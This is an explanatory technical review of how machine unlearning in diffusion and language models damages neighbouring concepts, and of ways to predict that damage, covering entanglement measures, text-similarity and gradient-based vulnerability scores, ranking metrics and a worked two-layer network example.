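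In *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) compared concepts within one model, Stable Diffusion v1.4. It is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over many steps, guided by a written prompt. They recorded activations halfway through this process and found that prompts for one concept tended to produce activations in the same region. The regions for horse, pony and donkey were close together, while the region for castle was well away from them.

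The researchers define an entanglement coefficient, κ, as the share of the target's region that also belongs to other concepts:

κ = volume shared with other concepts / volume of the target's region

They estimate it by counting how many of the target's activations lie close to an activation from at least one neighbouring concept. "Close" means within the median distance between the target's own activations. The estimates were 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle. Castle's value was low even though it had six neighbours, only one fewer than horse. With mare as the only neighbour, horse's value was still 0.78.

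Their theorem gives a minimum amount of disturbance to other concepts:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

Here ε is the highest probability, over all possible prompts, that the edited model still draws the target. γ is the average distance activations move on prompts for other concepts. L limits how quickly the probability of drawing a concept can change as activations move. With ε at 0.05 and L at 1, the minimum is 0.77 for horse and 0.26 for castle. If κ is above zero, even perfect erasure has to disturb other concepts.

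If a prompt reliably produces a horse, an edit that lowers the probability of a horse from nearly 1 to ε must move the activations by at least (1 − ε)/L. A share κ of the region it disturbs also represents donkeys and ponies, so their activations move too.

This result concerns the first two premises, that concepts share parts and that unlearning changes those parts. It doesn't establish harm, because γ measures how far activations move, not how much worse the pictures get. The theorem also treats nearby activations as shared. An edit that could distinguish a horse prompt from a donkey prompt with similar activations might change the activations for one and not the other, so the theorem depends on assumptions about how smoothly the model behaves. The researchers checked those assumptions only on natural variations of their prompts, but the proof requires them to hold for every prompt.

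They tested thirteen unlearning methods for actual harm. Some change the model's weights, and others intervene only while it generates a picture. None both erased the target strongly and preserved neighbouring concepts well. The table shows two extremes, averaged over five targets. Indirect recovery is how often the target reappeared when a prompt described its usual surroundings without naming it, such as "a jockey at a racetrack" for horse.

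| Method | Indirect recovery (lower is better) | Preservation of neighbours (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| STEREO, which fine-tunes the model to resist attempts to bring the target back | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| SEOT, which alters the representation of the prompt | 24.5 | 85.1 |

When the target was horse, STEREO also ruined pictures of donkeys. ESD, an older fine-tuning method, preserved donkeys, but the model still drew horses in response to indirect prompts. Three methods designed to protect other concepts, CPE, TRUST and SAFREE, balanced erasure and preservation better but still traded one for the other.

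With STEREO, preservation of neighbours fell steadily as the overlap κ rose, from 32.0 for castle to 1.8 for dog. The relationship was less regular for the other methods. Even castle's score with STEREO was well below SEOT's average, although only about a quarter of castle's region overlaps with its neighbours. Overlap helps explain why dog's neighbours were damaged more than castle's, but much of the damage around castle must have another cause, such as the strength of STEREO's edits.

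The pattern with κ also appeared in SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion. But in FLUX, another image generator, the part that processes the prompt showed no measurable overlap between any of the five targets and their neighbours, yet unlearning still damaged the neighbours in particular. Concepts that appear separate when a model processes the prompt can therefore overlap later, when it generates the image.

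## Predicting damage from text similarity, and how a ranking is tested

Before unlearning virology, an engineer wants to know which other subjects are most at risk. One guess that takes little compute is that the subjects whose texts most resemble the forget set will be damaged most. Testing this guess requires a definition of vulnerability, a way to compare the predicted ranking with the measured damage, and a simpler ranking that it should outperform.

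### Vulnerability and general fragility

A concept's vulnerability is the damage it suffers under a particular combination of model, forget set, unlearning method and update strength. Changing any of these can change how concepts rank. In the earlier example with two weights, concept A had lost more than concept B after three ascent steps but less after four, so neither was more vulnerable in general. Strength can be measured by the number of steps or by the rise in loss on the forget set. Fixing the rise in loss makes runs with different forget sets easier to compare.

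General fragility is a concept's tendency to be damaged by any update. We can estimate it by averaging the concept's damage over many forget sets. The table shows the difference using invented rises in loss.

| Concept | After unlearning virology | After unlearning Harry Potter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Fantasy films | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Welsh poetry | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

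Welsh poetry is the most fragile of the three, but it isn't the most vulnerable to either forget set, so a ranking by fragility would wrongly put it first for both.

In ordinary fine-tuning, a document's own fragility explains much of how badly the model forgets it. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, trained copies of OLMo, an open language model, on 85 tasks and measured how much the loss rose on about 140,000 documents from its original training data. They then approximated each rise as one number for the task multiplied by one number for the document. If this were exact, the loss would rise most on the same documents whatever the model learned. The approximation explained more than half of the variation, and adding two more such products raised this to at least 69%.

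Part of that success comes from some tasks causing more forgetting overall, which doesn't help to rank documents. In a comparison over 19 tasks, three patterns explained more than 88% of the variation for the older Pythia and MPT models but only about 65% for the newer OLMo2. Fine-tuning on new tasks differs from gradient ascent, so these percentages may not carry over to unlearning.

### Scoring a ranking

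Spearman's correlation compares the predicted order of the concepts with the observed one. If d is the difference between a concept's two ranks and n is the number of concepts, then, without ties:

Spearman = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 on average for random ones. For example, a score might rank five concepts by predicted damage as A, B, C, D, E, when the observed order is A, C, B, E, D.

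| Concept | Predicted rank | Observed rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so Spearman's correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Despite this high correlation, an engineer with time to check only two concepts would check A and B and miss C, the second worst hit. Recall, the share of the worst-hit concepts that the prediction finds, is only 50%, compared with an average of 40% for picking two of the five at random. If the observed order had been B, A, D, C, E, the correlation would still have been 0.8, but recall would have been 100%.

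Neither measure depends on the size of the damage, but R² does. It compares the squared errors of the predictions with those from predicting the average damage for every concept. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than the average, and a negative value means they are worse. If the true rises in loss are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the prediction doubles each one, Spearman's correlation is 1 and R² is −4.5. An engineer could not use this prediction to decide whether the damage is acceptable, but could still use it to choose which concepts to check first.

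A correlation computed over several forget sets can also be positive even when the predictor ranks the concepts wrongly for every set. Suppose two concepts are tested on each of two forget sets. Unlearning the first set causes damage of 0.8 and 0.7, and unlearning the second causes 0.3 and 0.2. A predictor that ranks the first set as more harmful but reverses the two concepts for each set gets a Spearman correlation of 0.6 over all four results, but −1 for each set separately. An engineer who has already chosen a forget set needs the ranking of concepts for that set.

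A vulnerability score should also beat a ranking by general fragility, since otherwise the forget set adds nothing to the prediction. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, included a baseline of this kind in their study of models that learn the correct answer to one question and then get others wrong. They corrected one error at a time with a short round of training, then checked which previously correct answers on 36 other tasks had changed. The baseline predicted that the model would lose an answer if earlier corrections had often caused it to do so. Their own predictor used this history along with the inner product of learned representations of two examples to predict whether correcting one would damage the other.

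They scored the baseline and their predictor with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of predicted losses that happened. When they updated all 400 million weights of BART0, the baseline scored 55.8 and their predictor 67.2. For the larger FLAN-T5, the scores were 48.4 and 51.5, so knowing which error the training had corrected improved the predictions only slightly.

The baseline was hardest to beat on unfamiliar tasks. In a separate test on BART0, the researchers trained the predictor on corrections from some tasks and tested it on corrections from others. The full predictor scored 50.1 and the baseline 46.2, but a version of the predictor without information about past losses scored only 34.9. On familiar tasks, that version had scored 74.2 and the baseline 60.5. Testing only on familiar tasks would therefore have made learned similarity look far more reliable than it was.

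### Topic and sentence form

Dolgova and Stich's result for linear regression gives a theoretical reason to expect similarity to predict damage. In a deep network, though, the relevant similarity is between the model's own internal representations, and text similarity measured by word counts or a separate language model is only a proxy for it.

Tests on language models support the idea that unlearning does more damage to facts close to the forgotten ones. *What Should LLMs Forget* reports that damage concentrates near the forget set, and it trains more often on retain questions close to that set. *GONE* (2026), which proposes a method for unlearning connected facts, sorted the facts to be kept by how similar their internal representations were to those of the forgotten facts. After unlearning, the model's average probability for the correct answer differed by 10 points between the most and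 least similar quarters. Part of this gap could have existed before unlearning, because the comparison didn't measure the change in probability.

Two texts can be similar in topic or only in form. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, unlearned facts about ten famous people and compared the damage to three groups of questions. If the model had to forget J. K. Rowling, for example, the first group would contain questions about other writers, such as which river Mark Twain piloted a steamboat on. The second would contain questions about people connected with her, such as what Emma Watson's first lead role was. The third would contain questions with the same form as those in the forget set. The forget set included "When was J. K. Rowling born?", so the third group might include "When was Nelson Mandela born?"

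To measure form, Chang and Lee replaced names, dates and similar details with placeholders and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one question into the other:

similarity = 1 − number of edits / length of the longer question

The questions about Rowling's and Mandela's birth dates become identical and score 1. "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" differ by two edits over 17 characters, so they score 0.88, although one asks for a date and the other for a place.

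The drop was largest for questions with the same form, and larger still when their subjects also shared a profession or a connection with the target. The researchers had kept only questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning, so the differences between groups didn't come from how many answers it already knew. A ranking of people by closeness to Rowling would probably have put Mandela near the bottom. The result is consistent with the large gradient overlap between the sentences about Paris and Madrid, and with Peleg and colleagues' finding that forgetting the Challenger disaster harmed answers to questions that resembled the forget set only in form.

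In ordinary fine-tuning, text similarity can fail to predict forgetting at all. In the OLMo experiments, Jin and Ren found that forgetting had a correlation of −0.05 with the similarity between the words in the task and the document, and 0.02 with the similarity between their text representations. Similarity scores based on gradients reached at most 0.06. Jin and Ren also trained a predictor on sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. On types of task absent from its training, this predictor did worse in all five comparisons than a method that just adds a number for the task to a number for the document. The simpler method had the advantage of using measurements of forgetting on 30 documents after fine-tuning, which are not available before an update.

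These results show that a plausible measure of similarity can carry almost no information about which text a model will forget. They don't rule out similarity as a guide to unlearning. The fine-tuning tasks were instructions with answers, while most of the documents were ordinary web text, so few of the pairs may have been similar in a useful sense. The results also may not apply to gradient ascent, which starts from text the model already predicts well.

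### Damage across ten Wikipedia domains

Su and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether text similarity predicts unlearning damage. They used a small language model to turn passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, into embeddings of 384 numbers each. They then clustered the embeddings into ten domains and discarded passages that fitted none of them. From each domain they drew ten datasets, each with 50 passages to forget and separate passages for retention and evaluation.

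They unlearned all 100 forget sets from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after adjusting the logits to suppress the target text. Each of the 600 runs made five passes through the forget set. After each run, they measured perplexity on the forget set, on other passages from the same domain, and on passages from the other nine domains.

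The 100 forget sets provide less evidence than 100 independent sets would. Ten sets of 50 passages need 500 passages to avoid overlap, but the median domain had only 346 and the smallest had 202. In at least half of the domains, some forget sets must have shared passages.

The table shows the average results for gradient ascent on Llama. The rise in loss is the logarithm of the mean perplexity ratio, so it only approximates the average rise. Accuracy is measured on multiple-choice questions that the researchers generated from the passages.

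| Text tested | Mean perplexity ratio | Approximate rise in loss | Accuracy (%) | Drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 1.65 | 61.4 → 52.1 | 9.3 |
| Same domain | 3.80 | 1.34 | 57.9 → 54.3 | 3.6 |
| Other domains | 2.42 | 0.88 | 59.0 → 56.2 | 2.9 |

By both loss and accuracy, unlearning damaged the forget set most, the same domain less and the other domains least. But it looks more selective by accuracy. Damage to the other domains was about 54% of the damage to the forget set by loss, compared with 31% by accuracy. The difference between the same domain and the others is clear by loss but only 0.7 points by accuracy. Su and colleagues list slightly lower perplexity ratios (4.97, 3.49 and 2.31) beside the accuracy scores without explaining why they differ.

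Perplexity is measured over every word in a passage, and ascent also suppresses the common words and stock phrases found in Wikipedia articles on any subject. Some of the damage in other domains may therefore be a loss of Wikipedia's style, and the model may still be able to answer questions about most of the facts. The accuracy test covered only this combination of model and algorithm, so it doesn't show whether the same gap appears with others.

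The order of the three averages was the same for all six combinations, although the amount of damage varied widely. Gradient ascent multiplied perplexity on Qwen's forget sets by 12.85 on average. For NPO and UNDIAL, the average multipliers on the forget sets were between 1.05 and 1.65. Domains also differed within each combination. When the researchers compared pairs of domains under NPO and UNDIAL on Llama, some forget sets caused unusually broad damage, and some domains were damaged more than others under many different forget sets, as would happen if those domains were fragile in general.

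Su and colleagues argue that forget sets are worth checking individually because their effects vary, and they report a 2.15-fold spread across the 100 forget sets for gradient ascent on Llama. But they also give 2.15 as the ratio of the average on the forget set (5.20) to the average on other domains (2.42), which matches the division. One of the two uses is probably a mistake, so the figure is weak evidence of how much forget sets differ.

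### Predicting the damage from the passages

To predict damage, Su and colleagues paired each forget set with each evaluation set and defined a damage ratio, ρ:

ρ = log(perplexity ratio on the evaluation set) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

A ρ of 0 means the evaluation set was unaffected, 1 means its loss rose as much as the forget set's, and a value above 1 means it rose more. With the average figures for Llama, ρ is about 0.81 for the same domain and 0.54 for other domains.

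The ratio adjusts for some runs forgetting more than others. Within a single run, every pair has the same denominator, so dividing by it leaves the ranking unchanged. Estimating the total damage from a predicted ρ also requires knowing how much the forget set's perplexity will rise. The ratio is sensitive to noise when a method forgets only slightly. If perplexity on the forget set rises by 5%, a 1% rise elsewhere gives a ρ of 0.2.

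The predictor uses 80 features of the two sets of passages. Some describe one set alone, such as the length of its passages, the variety of its words, and how tightly its embeddings cluster. Others compare the two sets. The most important comparisons are the distance and cosine similarity between the two sets' centroids, where a centroid is the average of a set's embeddings. The other comparisons are ratios, such as the average word count of one set divided by that of the other.

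A centroid suits these forget sets because each covers one domain. If a forget set were half virology and half Harry Potter, its centroid could lie between the two subjects and close to neither. For mixed sets, Dolgova and Stich suggest finding the nearest neighbours of each example, or of each cluster of examples. They propose this for choosing training data, but it would also make sense for a vulnerability score.

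Su and colleagues trained three standard regression models to predict ρ from the features. They trained a separate predictor for each combination of language model and unlearning algorithm. Ridge regression adds up weighted features and penalises large weights. A random forest averages many decision trees, and XGBoost builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

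They used two tests. In leave-one-domain-out testing, they set aside all the forget sets from one of nine domains, trained on the other eight, and repeated this for each of the nine. The second test used a tenth domain, held out until the end. The table shows the best R² among the three regression models in the first test, that same model's R² on the tenth domain, and the highest R² that any of the three models reached on the tenth domain.

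| Language model and algorithm | Best leave-one-domain-out R² | Same regression model, held-out domain | Best of three, held-out domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 (random forest) | 0.57 | 0.71 (XGBoost) |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 (XGBoost) | 0.56 | 0.58 (random forest) |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 (XGBoost) | 0.82 | 0.87 (random forest) |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 (random forest) | 0.50 | 0.75 (ridge) |
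| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 (random forest) | 0.51 | 0.69 (XGBoost) |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 (XGBoost) | 0.87 | 0.89 (random forest) |

The middle column is closest to what an engineer would experience, because nobody can choose the best regression model for a new domain before seeing the damage. In that column, the predictions for gradient ascent explain only about half of the variation, which is a large drop. The predictions for UNDIAL lost much less accuracy. With only one held-out domain, though, we can't tell whether a drop as large as gradient ascent's is typical.

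The distance between the centroids of the forget and evaluation sets had the largest coefficient in the ridge regression, with greater distance predicting less damage. Forget sets with longer and more similar passages tended to cause more damage, and features of the evaluation set alone mattered less. Su and colleagues conclude that the relation between the sets matters more than either set's own properties. The individual coefficients are hard to interpret because centroid distance and cosine similarity measure nearly the same thing. The roughly 10,000 pairs come from only 100 runs, so the reported significance levels are likely to be too strong if they treat the pairs as independent.

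The results for ranking quality conflict. In one place, the paper gives a Spearman correlation of 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL under leave-one-domain-out testing. Elsewhere, it gives much lower correlations for Llama under what it describes as the same procedure:

| Algorithm | Centroid features only | All features |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.56 |
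| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

One set of figures might combine all the runs while the other averages over separate rankings, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. If 0.54 is the right figure for gradient ascent, the ranking would help decide where to look first but would often miss badly damaged subjects. The paper doesn't report recall of the worst-hit sets, which would be needed to check this directly.

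The centroid comparison shows that the other features help with gradient ascent and NPO. It doesn't show how much of the prediction comes from general fragility, the tendency of some evaluation sets to be damaged whatever the forget set is. Leave-one-domain-out testing holds out the domain of the forget set, but evaluation sets from the other domains can appear in both training and testing. A predictor could learn to recognize the fragile sets by their length and vocabulary without learning anything about a new forget set. A fair baseline would rank evaluation sets by their average damage in the training runs. The researchers had the measurements for this comparison but don't report it.

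They tested whether predictions responded to risk by keeping each trained predictor fixed and giving it evaluation data with an increasing share of high-risk passages. The predicted damage rose steadily, so the predictors can tell high-risk passages from low-risk ones on average. But a predictor that had learned only general fragility might also pass this test.

Su and colleagues present the predictor as a way to avoid compute-intensive unlearning runs, and it can assess a new forget set without gradients or an unlearned model. But to get its training labels, they completed 90 runs for each combination of model and algorithm and measured perplexity across the evaluation sets after every run. The features depend only on the passages, so they are identical for Llama and Qwen, and the labels are the predictor's only source of information about how the two models differ. Extending it to a new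 model or algorithm would probably require new runs.

For a single deletion request, it would be easier to run gradient ascent on a copy of the model and measure the damage. The predictor makes more sense for a company that expects to compare hundreds of possible forget sets on one model. Ranking subjects by centroid distance without any regression would need no unlearning runs. The centroid results in the table don't show how well that would work, because they also came from trained regression models.

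### Asking a language model which concepts are close

A language model can also judge similarity directly. *Automating Evaluation of Diffusion Model Unlearning with (Vision-) Language Model World Knowledge* (Yeats, Hannan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with a tool called autoeval-dmun. Given a target such as "Formula 1 car", the tool prompts a language model three times for ten nearby concepts and removes duplicates. It then shuffles the list and prompts the model to sort it by relevance to the target, also three times, and keeps the ten concepts with the best average rank.

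To measure damage, the researchers generated 30 images of each concept before unlearning and 30 afterwards, and compared them using kernel inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ based on features from an image-recognition network. They used two unlearning methods other than gradient ascent. ESD fine-tunes the image generator, and Receler adds small networks trained to erase the target.

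When "Formula 1 car" was unlearned, the concepts that the language models ranked as closer to it tended to change more. This held for both unlearning methods and all the language models tested. The correlation was generally stronger for more capable language models, and the results for "Van Gogh style" followed the same trend. Unlike Su and colleagues' predictor, this ranking needs no earlier unlearning runs, so it is closer to a forecast that an engineer could make for a first unlearning request.

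The evidence is thin, however. Each correlation covers only ten concepts, so a Spearman correlation must reach about 0.65 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. The language models also ranked different lists. The smallest, with eight billion weights, listed "Indycar" and "Indy car" as separate concepts, while the largest listed particular racing cars such as the Chaparral 2J. A stronger correlation could therefore come from a better choice of concepts, not only from a better ranking. The distance between images also includes changes that don't make a picture worse, so a picture that changed a lot may still show the concept well.

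The pattern fits a third target, Mickey Mouse, only loosely. Yeats and colleagues name Donald Duck, Goofy and Winnie the Pooh as similar characters that unlearning affected more. The smallest language model had ranked Donald Duck and Goofy first and second, but Winnie the Pooh only eighth out of ten.

Some of the listed concepts also belong to the target. For "Van Gogh style", both the smallest and the largest language models ranked *The Starry Night* as the closest concept, and the smallest also listed *The Night Café*. Van Gogh painted both, so losing the ability to draw them is part of the intended unlearning. Counting them as non-target concepts makes the predicted ranking look better, because the top of the list is almost certain to show a large change.

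## Ranking concepts by vulnerability from inside the model

The text similarity between two concepts is the same for every model, even if one model uses the same neurons for medicine and virology and another uses different ones. A mechanistic ranking orders concepts by how much they overlap with the target concept in the model's activations or gradients, measured before unlearning. Researchers have tested parts of this idea on image classifiers and on other kinds of weight update, with encouraging results. Nobody appears to have published a rank correlation between an internal score and the damage that gradient ascent does to non-target concepts in a language model.

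### The procedure

A complete test would have six steps:

1. Choose the candidate concepts and collect two sets of passages about each, one for scoring and one for measuring damage.
2. Run the forget set and the scoring passages through the unmodified model and record activations or gradients.
3. Compute an overlap score between the forget set and each concept.
4. Sort the concepts by score and fix the order before changing any weights.
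5. Run gradient ascent on a copy of the model until the forget loss has risen by a chosen amount, stopping well short of collapse.
6. Measure the rise in loss on each concept's second set of passages, and compare the two orders.

Recording gradients involves few choices because the gradient of the loss covers every token and weight, but recording activations requires choosing a layer and token position. *What Should LLMs Forget* shows why position matters with the sentence "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*", where only the book's title carries the fact. It found that unlearning changes a model's predictions mostly at such tokens. Comparing activations averaged over the whole sentence would mainly measure similarity in grammar. But plain ascent on whole sentences also lowers the probability of ordinary words, so activations from the book's title alone would miss some of the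 relevant overlap.

The procedure saves compute mainly when an engineer compares many forget sets. It saves little for a single forget set, because scoring requires a pass over every concept, and measuring the loss on every concept is already most of the work in a trial run. With 100 forget sets and 100 concepts, the engineer makes 200 recordings, one for each forget set and each concept, and then calculates all 10,000 scores with simple arithmetic. Trial runs would require 100 unlearned models and 10,000 measurements of damage.

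Storing gradients then becomes a problem. At two bytes per number, one gradient of a model with eight billion weights takes 16 gigabytes, so 200 gradients would take 3.2 terabytes. An activation vector of 4,096 numbers takes about eight kilobytes.

### Four ways to score overlap

The table compares four possible scores. As before, g_f is the gradient of the forget loss, and g_c and H_c are the gradient and Hessian of the concept's loss.

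| Score | What it captures | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient inner product, g_f · g_c | Slope of the concept's loss along the update, including its sign | A backward pass for each concept | Damage from curvature |
| Curvature-weighted product, g_f′H_c g_f | How sharply the concept's loss bends along the update | Two extra loss measurements for each concept | Slope, and later changes in the forget gradient |
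| Shared active neurons | Whether the same neurons respond to both subjects | A forward pass for each concept | Directions, signs and each neuron's effect on the output |
| Shared sparse-autoencoder features | Whether the same learned directions are active for both | Forward passes, plus training the autoencoder if none exists | Anything the autoencoder fails to capture, and each feature's effect on the output |

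The gradient and curvature products are the two terms of the Taylor expansion described earlier, so together they estimate the rise in loss. Combining them requires choosing the length of the run in advance, because curvature matters more the further the weights move. Counting neurons or features doesn't require this, but it measures only the degree of overlap, not whether the concept will get worse or better.

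Many studies divide the gradient inner product by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives their cosine similarity. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) introduced this measure as GradSim, to predict which facts would change after an edit to a related one. For example, it compares the gradient for Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship with the gradient for the language he speaks. Because the cosine leaves out the gradients' lengths, it can rank concepts in the wrong order. If the forget gradient has length 1, GradSim ranks a concept with a gradient of length 0.1 and a cosine of 0.9 as more vulnerable than one with length 1 and a cosine of 0.3, even though their slope terms are 0.09 and 0.3.

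A high cosine also doesn't always mean harm. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) measures gradient cosines on the model before an edit, along with the similarity of the activations entering the edited layer, and uses both to explain why edits spread unevenly. It notes that close coupling helps when a neighbouring fact should change too. Coupling causes harm when the two facts need to move in different directions, as a target and a non-target concept do in unlearning.

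A related calculation can show before unlearning that some harm is inevitable. *How Hard Can It Be?* proves that, under a condition the model's owner can check, no small step can cause enough forgetting while keeping the retain loss within a set limit. But the condition treats the retain set as a single block, so it can't be used to identify which concept will be damaged.

### Counting shared neurons

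To count shared neurons, a researcher must first decide when a neuron belongs to a concept. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026), which studies image generators, selects individual weights whose gradients exceed the average by a chosen number of standard deviations, and calls each one a "concept neuron." A different threshold or definition could change both the counts and the ranking.

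Sharing neurons with the forget set may also be too common to help rank concepts. *SIMU* (2025) labelled 1,768 neurons in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model as important only to the forget set, and 14,968 as "dual" neurons that also mattered to the retain set. When it restricted which neurons GradDiff could update, allowing changes to dual neurons gave better scores on retained knowledge than allowing changes only to the forget-only neurons. If sharing a neuron always led to damage, those scores should have been worse. However, GradDiff also trains on retain data, so it may have used the shared neurons to repair damage during training.

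Researchers have also used damage from unlearning to infer that concepts share neurons. *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (2025) tried to make models forget one language at a time by intervening on individual neurons. Forgetting English, Spanish or Hindi worked well, but forgetting German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic considerably lowered performance in at least one other language. The paper suggests that these languages rely on shared neuron values. This is plausible, but predicting the damage would have required measuring the overlap first. Another method in the paper, which considers neurons together instead of one by one, preserved the other languages better. That result favours vulnerability scores based on directions over counts of individual neurons.

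### Sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a long list of features. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of non-negative numbers z, most of them zero. Its decoder gives each feature q a direction d_q and adds up the results:

h ≈ b + Σ z_q d_q, summed over features

Here b is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large values of z, which keeps the number of active features small. Because there can be many more features than neurons, the features can separate concepts that the model stores in superposition.

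An overlap score can multiply each feature's average strength on the forget set by its average strength on the concept, then add the products. Suppose virology activates an infection feature at 3 and a protein feature at 2. If medicine activates only the infection feature, at 2, and cooking activates only the protein feature, at 0.5, then medicine scores 6 and cooking scores 1. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) measures a feature's strength as z_q multiplied by the length of d_q. Without the length factor, doubling d_q and halving z_q would change the measured strength but not the reconstruction.

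They also explain why an ordinary autoencoder may have no feature for a narrow target, such as one of TOFU's invented authors. An autoencoder reduces its reconstruction error most by capturing whatever varies most, and one author accounts for very little of the variation. In a layer of a Qwen model, the three strongest background directions had about 329 times the energy (squared size) of the three strongest directions left in the forget activations after removing that background. Under the paper's simplified formula, capturing another 1% of a background component that strong would reduce the error more than three times as much as capturing the whole target.

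A vulnerability score could end up based on broad features, such as TOFU's question format, that questions about every author activate. All the authors would then appear to overlap with the target about equally. Zehavi and colleagues avoid this by training the autoencoder to distinguish the target from retained text and selecting features that are much more active on the target than on the background. They use these features to remove the target during generation, not to rank the concepts at risk.

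Two concepts can also activate different features whose directions are nearly the same. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) therefore reports both the number of features that two concepts share and the highest cosine similarity between their directions. Its method trains the autoencoder to separate an image generator's concepts, which reduces the number of shared features to zero. This training changes only the autoencoder, so the generator's own representations of those concepts may still overlap. Because the count depends on the autoencoder, two autoencoders trained on the same model could rank its concepts differently.

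*Reviving Your MNEME* applies sparse features to a different task, comparing a model before and after a change to find side effects.

### A two-layer network worked by hand

In a very small network, an engineer can calculate the gradient inner product exactly and see what each kind of overlap contributes. Take a network with one hidden layer and no biases. Hidden neuron j has input weights w_j and computes:

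h_j(x) = max(0, w_j · x)

This function is called a ReLU. The neuron is active when w_j · x is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The network's output is Σ v_j h_j(x), where v_j is neuron j's output weight.

If v_j increases slightly, the output rises at a rate of h_j(x). If w_j changes, the output changes at a rate given by v_j x when the neuron is active, and doesn't change when it is inactive. These rates make up the gradient of the output. Multiplying the gradients for a concept c and a forget example f, weight by weight, and adding the results gives:

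K(c, f) = Σ h_j(c)h_j(f) + Σ v_j²(x_c · x_f)

The sum on the left comes from the output weights and covers all neurons. The sum on the right comes from the input weights and covers only neurons active for both c and f, so it is nonzero only if the two examples share active neurons and also have overlapping inputs. If each input is either 0 or 1, x_c · x_f is the number of inputs that are 1 for both examples.

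*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* applies ascent only to the input weights, so its calculations contain only terms like those on the right. Its guarantee therefore depends on the examples being nearly perpendicular, which makes x_c · x_f small.

In the following example, every output weight is 1 and the target's hidden activations are (2, 1, 0).

| Concept | Hidden activations | Inputs shared with the target | Contribution of output weights | Contribution of input weights | Score |
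|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| D | (0, 0, 3) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B shares neuron 1 with the target, so its score is 2 × 1 from the output weights plus 1² × 2 from the input weights. C shares neuron 2 with the target but none of the inputs. D shares as many inputs with the target as B does, but it activates neither of the target's neurons, so the score predicts that it is safe. Ranking by shared inputs would tie B with D and put C last, while counting shared neurons would tie B with C.

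A single ascent step confirms the order. Suppose the target has three inputs switched on, and the learning rate times the size of the target's error signal is 0.1. The output weights become 0.8, 0.9 and 1. B's output falls from 1 to 0.64, C's falls from 2 to 1.8, and D's stays at 3. The scores predicted falls of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The prediction for B is slightly too high because its activation and its output weight change at the same time.

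In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren derive a version of this forecast that doesn't need the learning rate. They divide the two examples' inner product by the updated example's inner product with itself, which gives the share of the updated example's change that passes to the other example. The target's inner product with itself is 2² + 1² + 2 × 3 = 11, so B should receive 36% of the target's change and C 18%. In the step above, the target's output fell by 1.01, and the outputs for B and C fell by 36% and 20% of that amount.

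The score describes changes in output, so predicting changes in loss also requires multiplying the score by the error signals of the two examples, as in the identity for deep networks. If the network should answer "yes" to both and is not already certain of either, the product is positive and ascent makes both worse.

Repeating the step eight times, still with a push of 0.1, lowers B's output by 1.01 and C's by 0.46, while D's remains unchanged. C's output stops falling after the fourth step, when neuron 2 no longer responds to the target. At the eighth step, neuron 1's output weight becomes negative. From then on, ascent lowers the target's output by making neuron 1 respond more strongly to the target's inputs, two of which D shares. With enough further steps, neuron 1 could switch on for D and lower D's output too. A score of zero on the original network therefore doesn't guarantee that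 a long run will leave a concept undamaged.

With biases, D would also no longer be perfectly safe. A bias on the output adds 1 to every score, and a bias on each hidden neuron adds v_j² for every neuron that two examples share. The scores become 6, 4 and 1, in the same order as before.

### Concepts visible in the weights

Adler and colleagues introduced combinatorial interpretability in 2025 as a framework for studying two-layer networks much like this one. Researchers train the network on a logical formula made of clauses, such as "inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 are all on, or inputs 5, 6, 7 and 8 are all on". The network should answer "yes" when at least one clause is true. Each clause stands for a concept, and the first-layer weights show which neurons detect it. "Positive" neurons have large weights on the inputs of one or more clauses and push the answer towards "yes". "Negative" neurons suppress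 wrong "yes" answers when many inputs are on but no clause is true.

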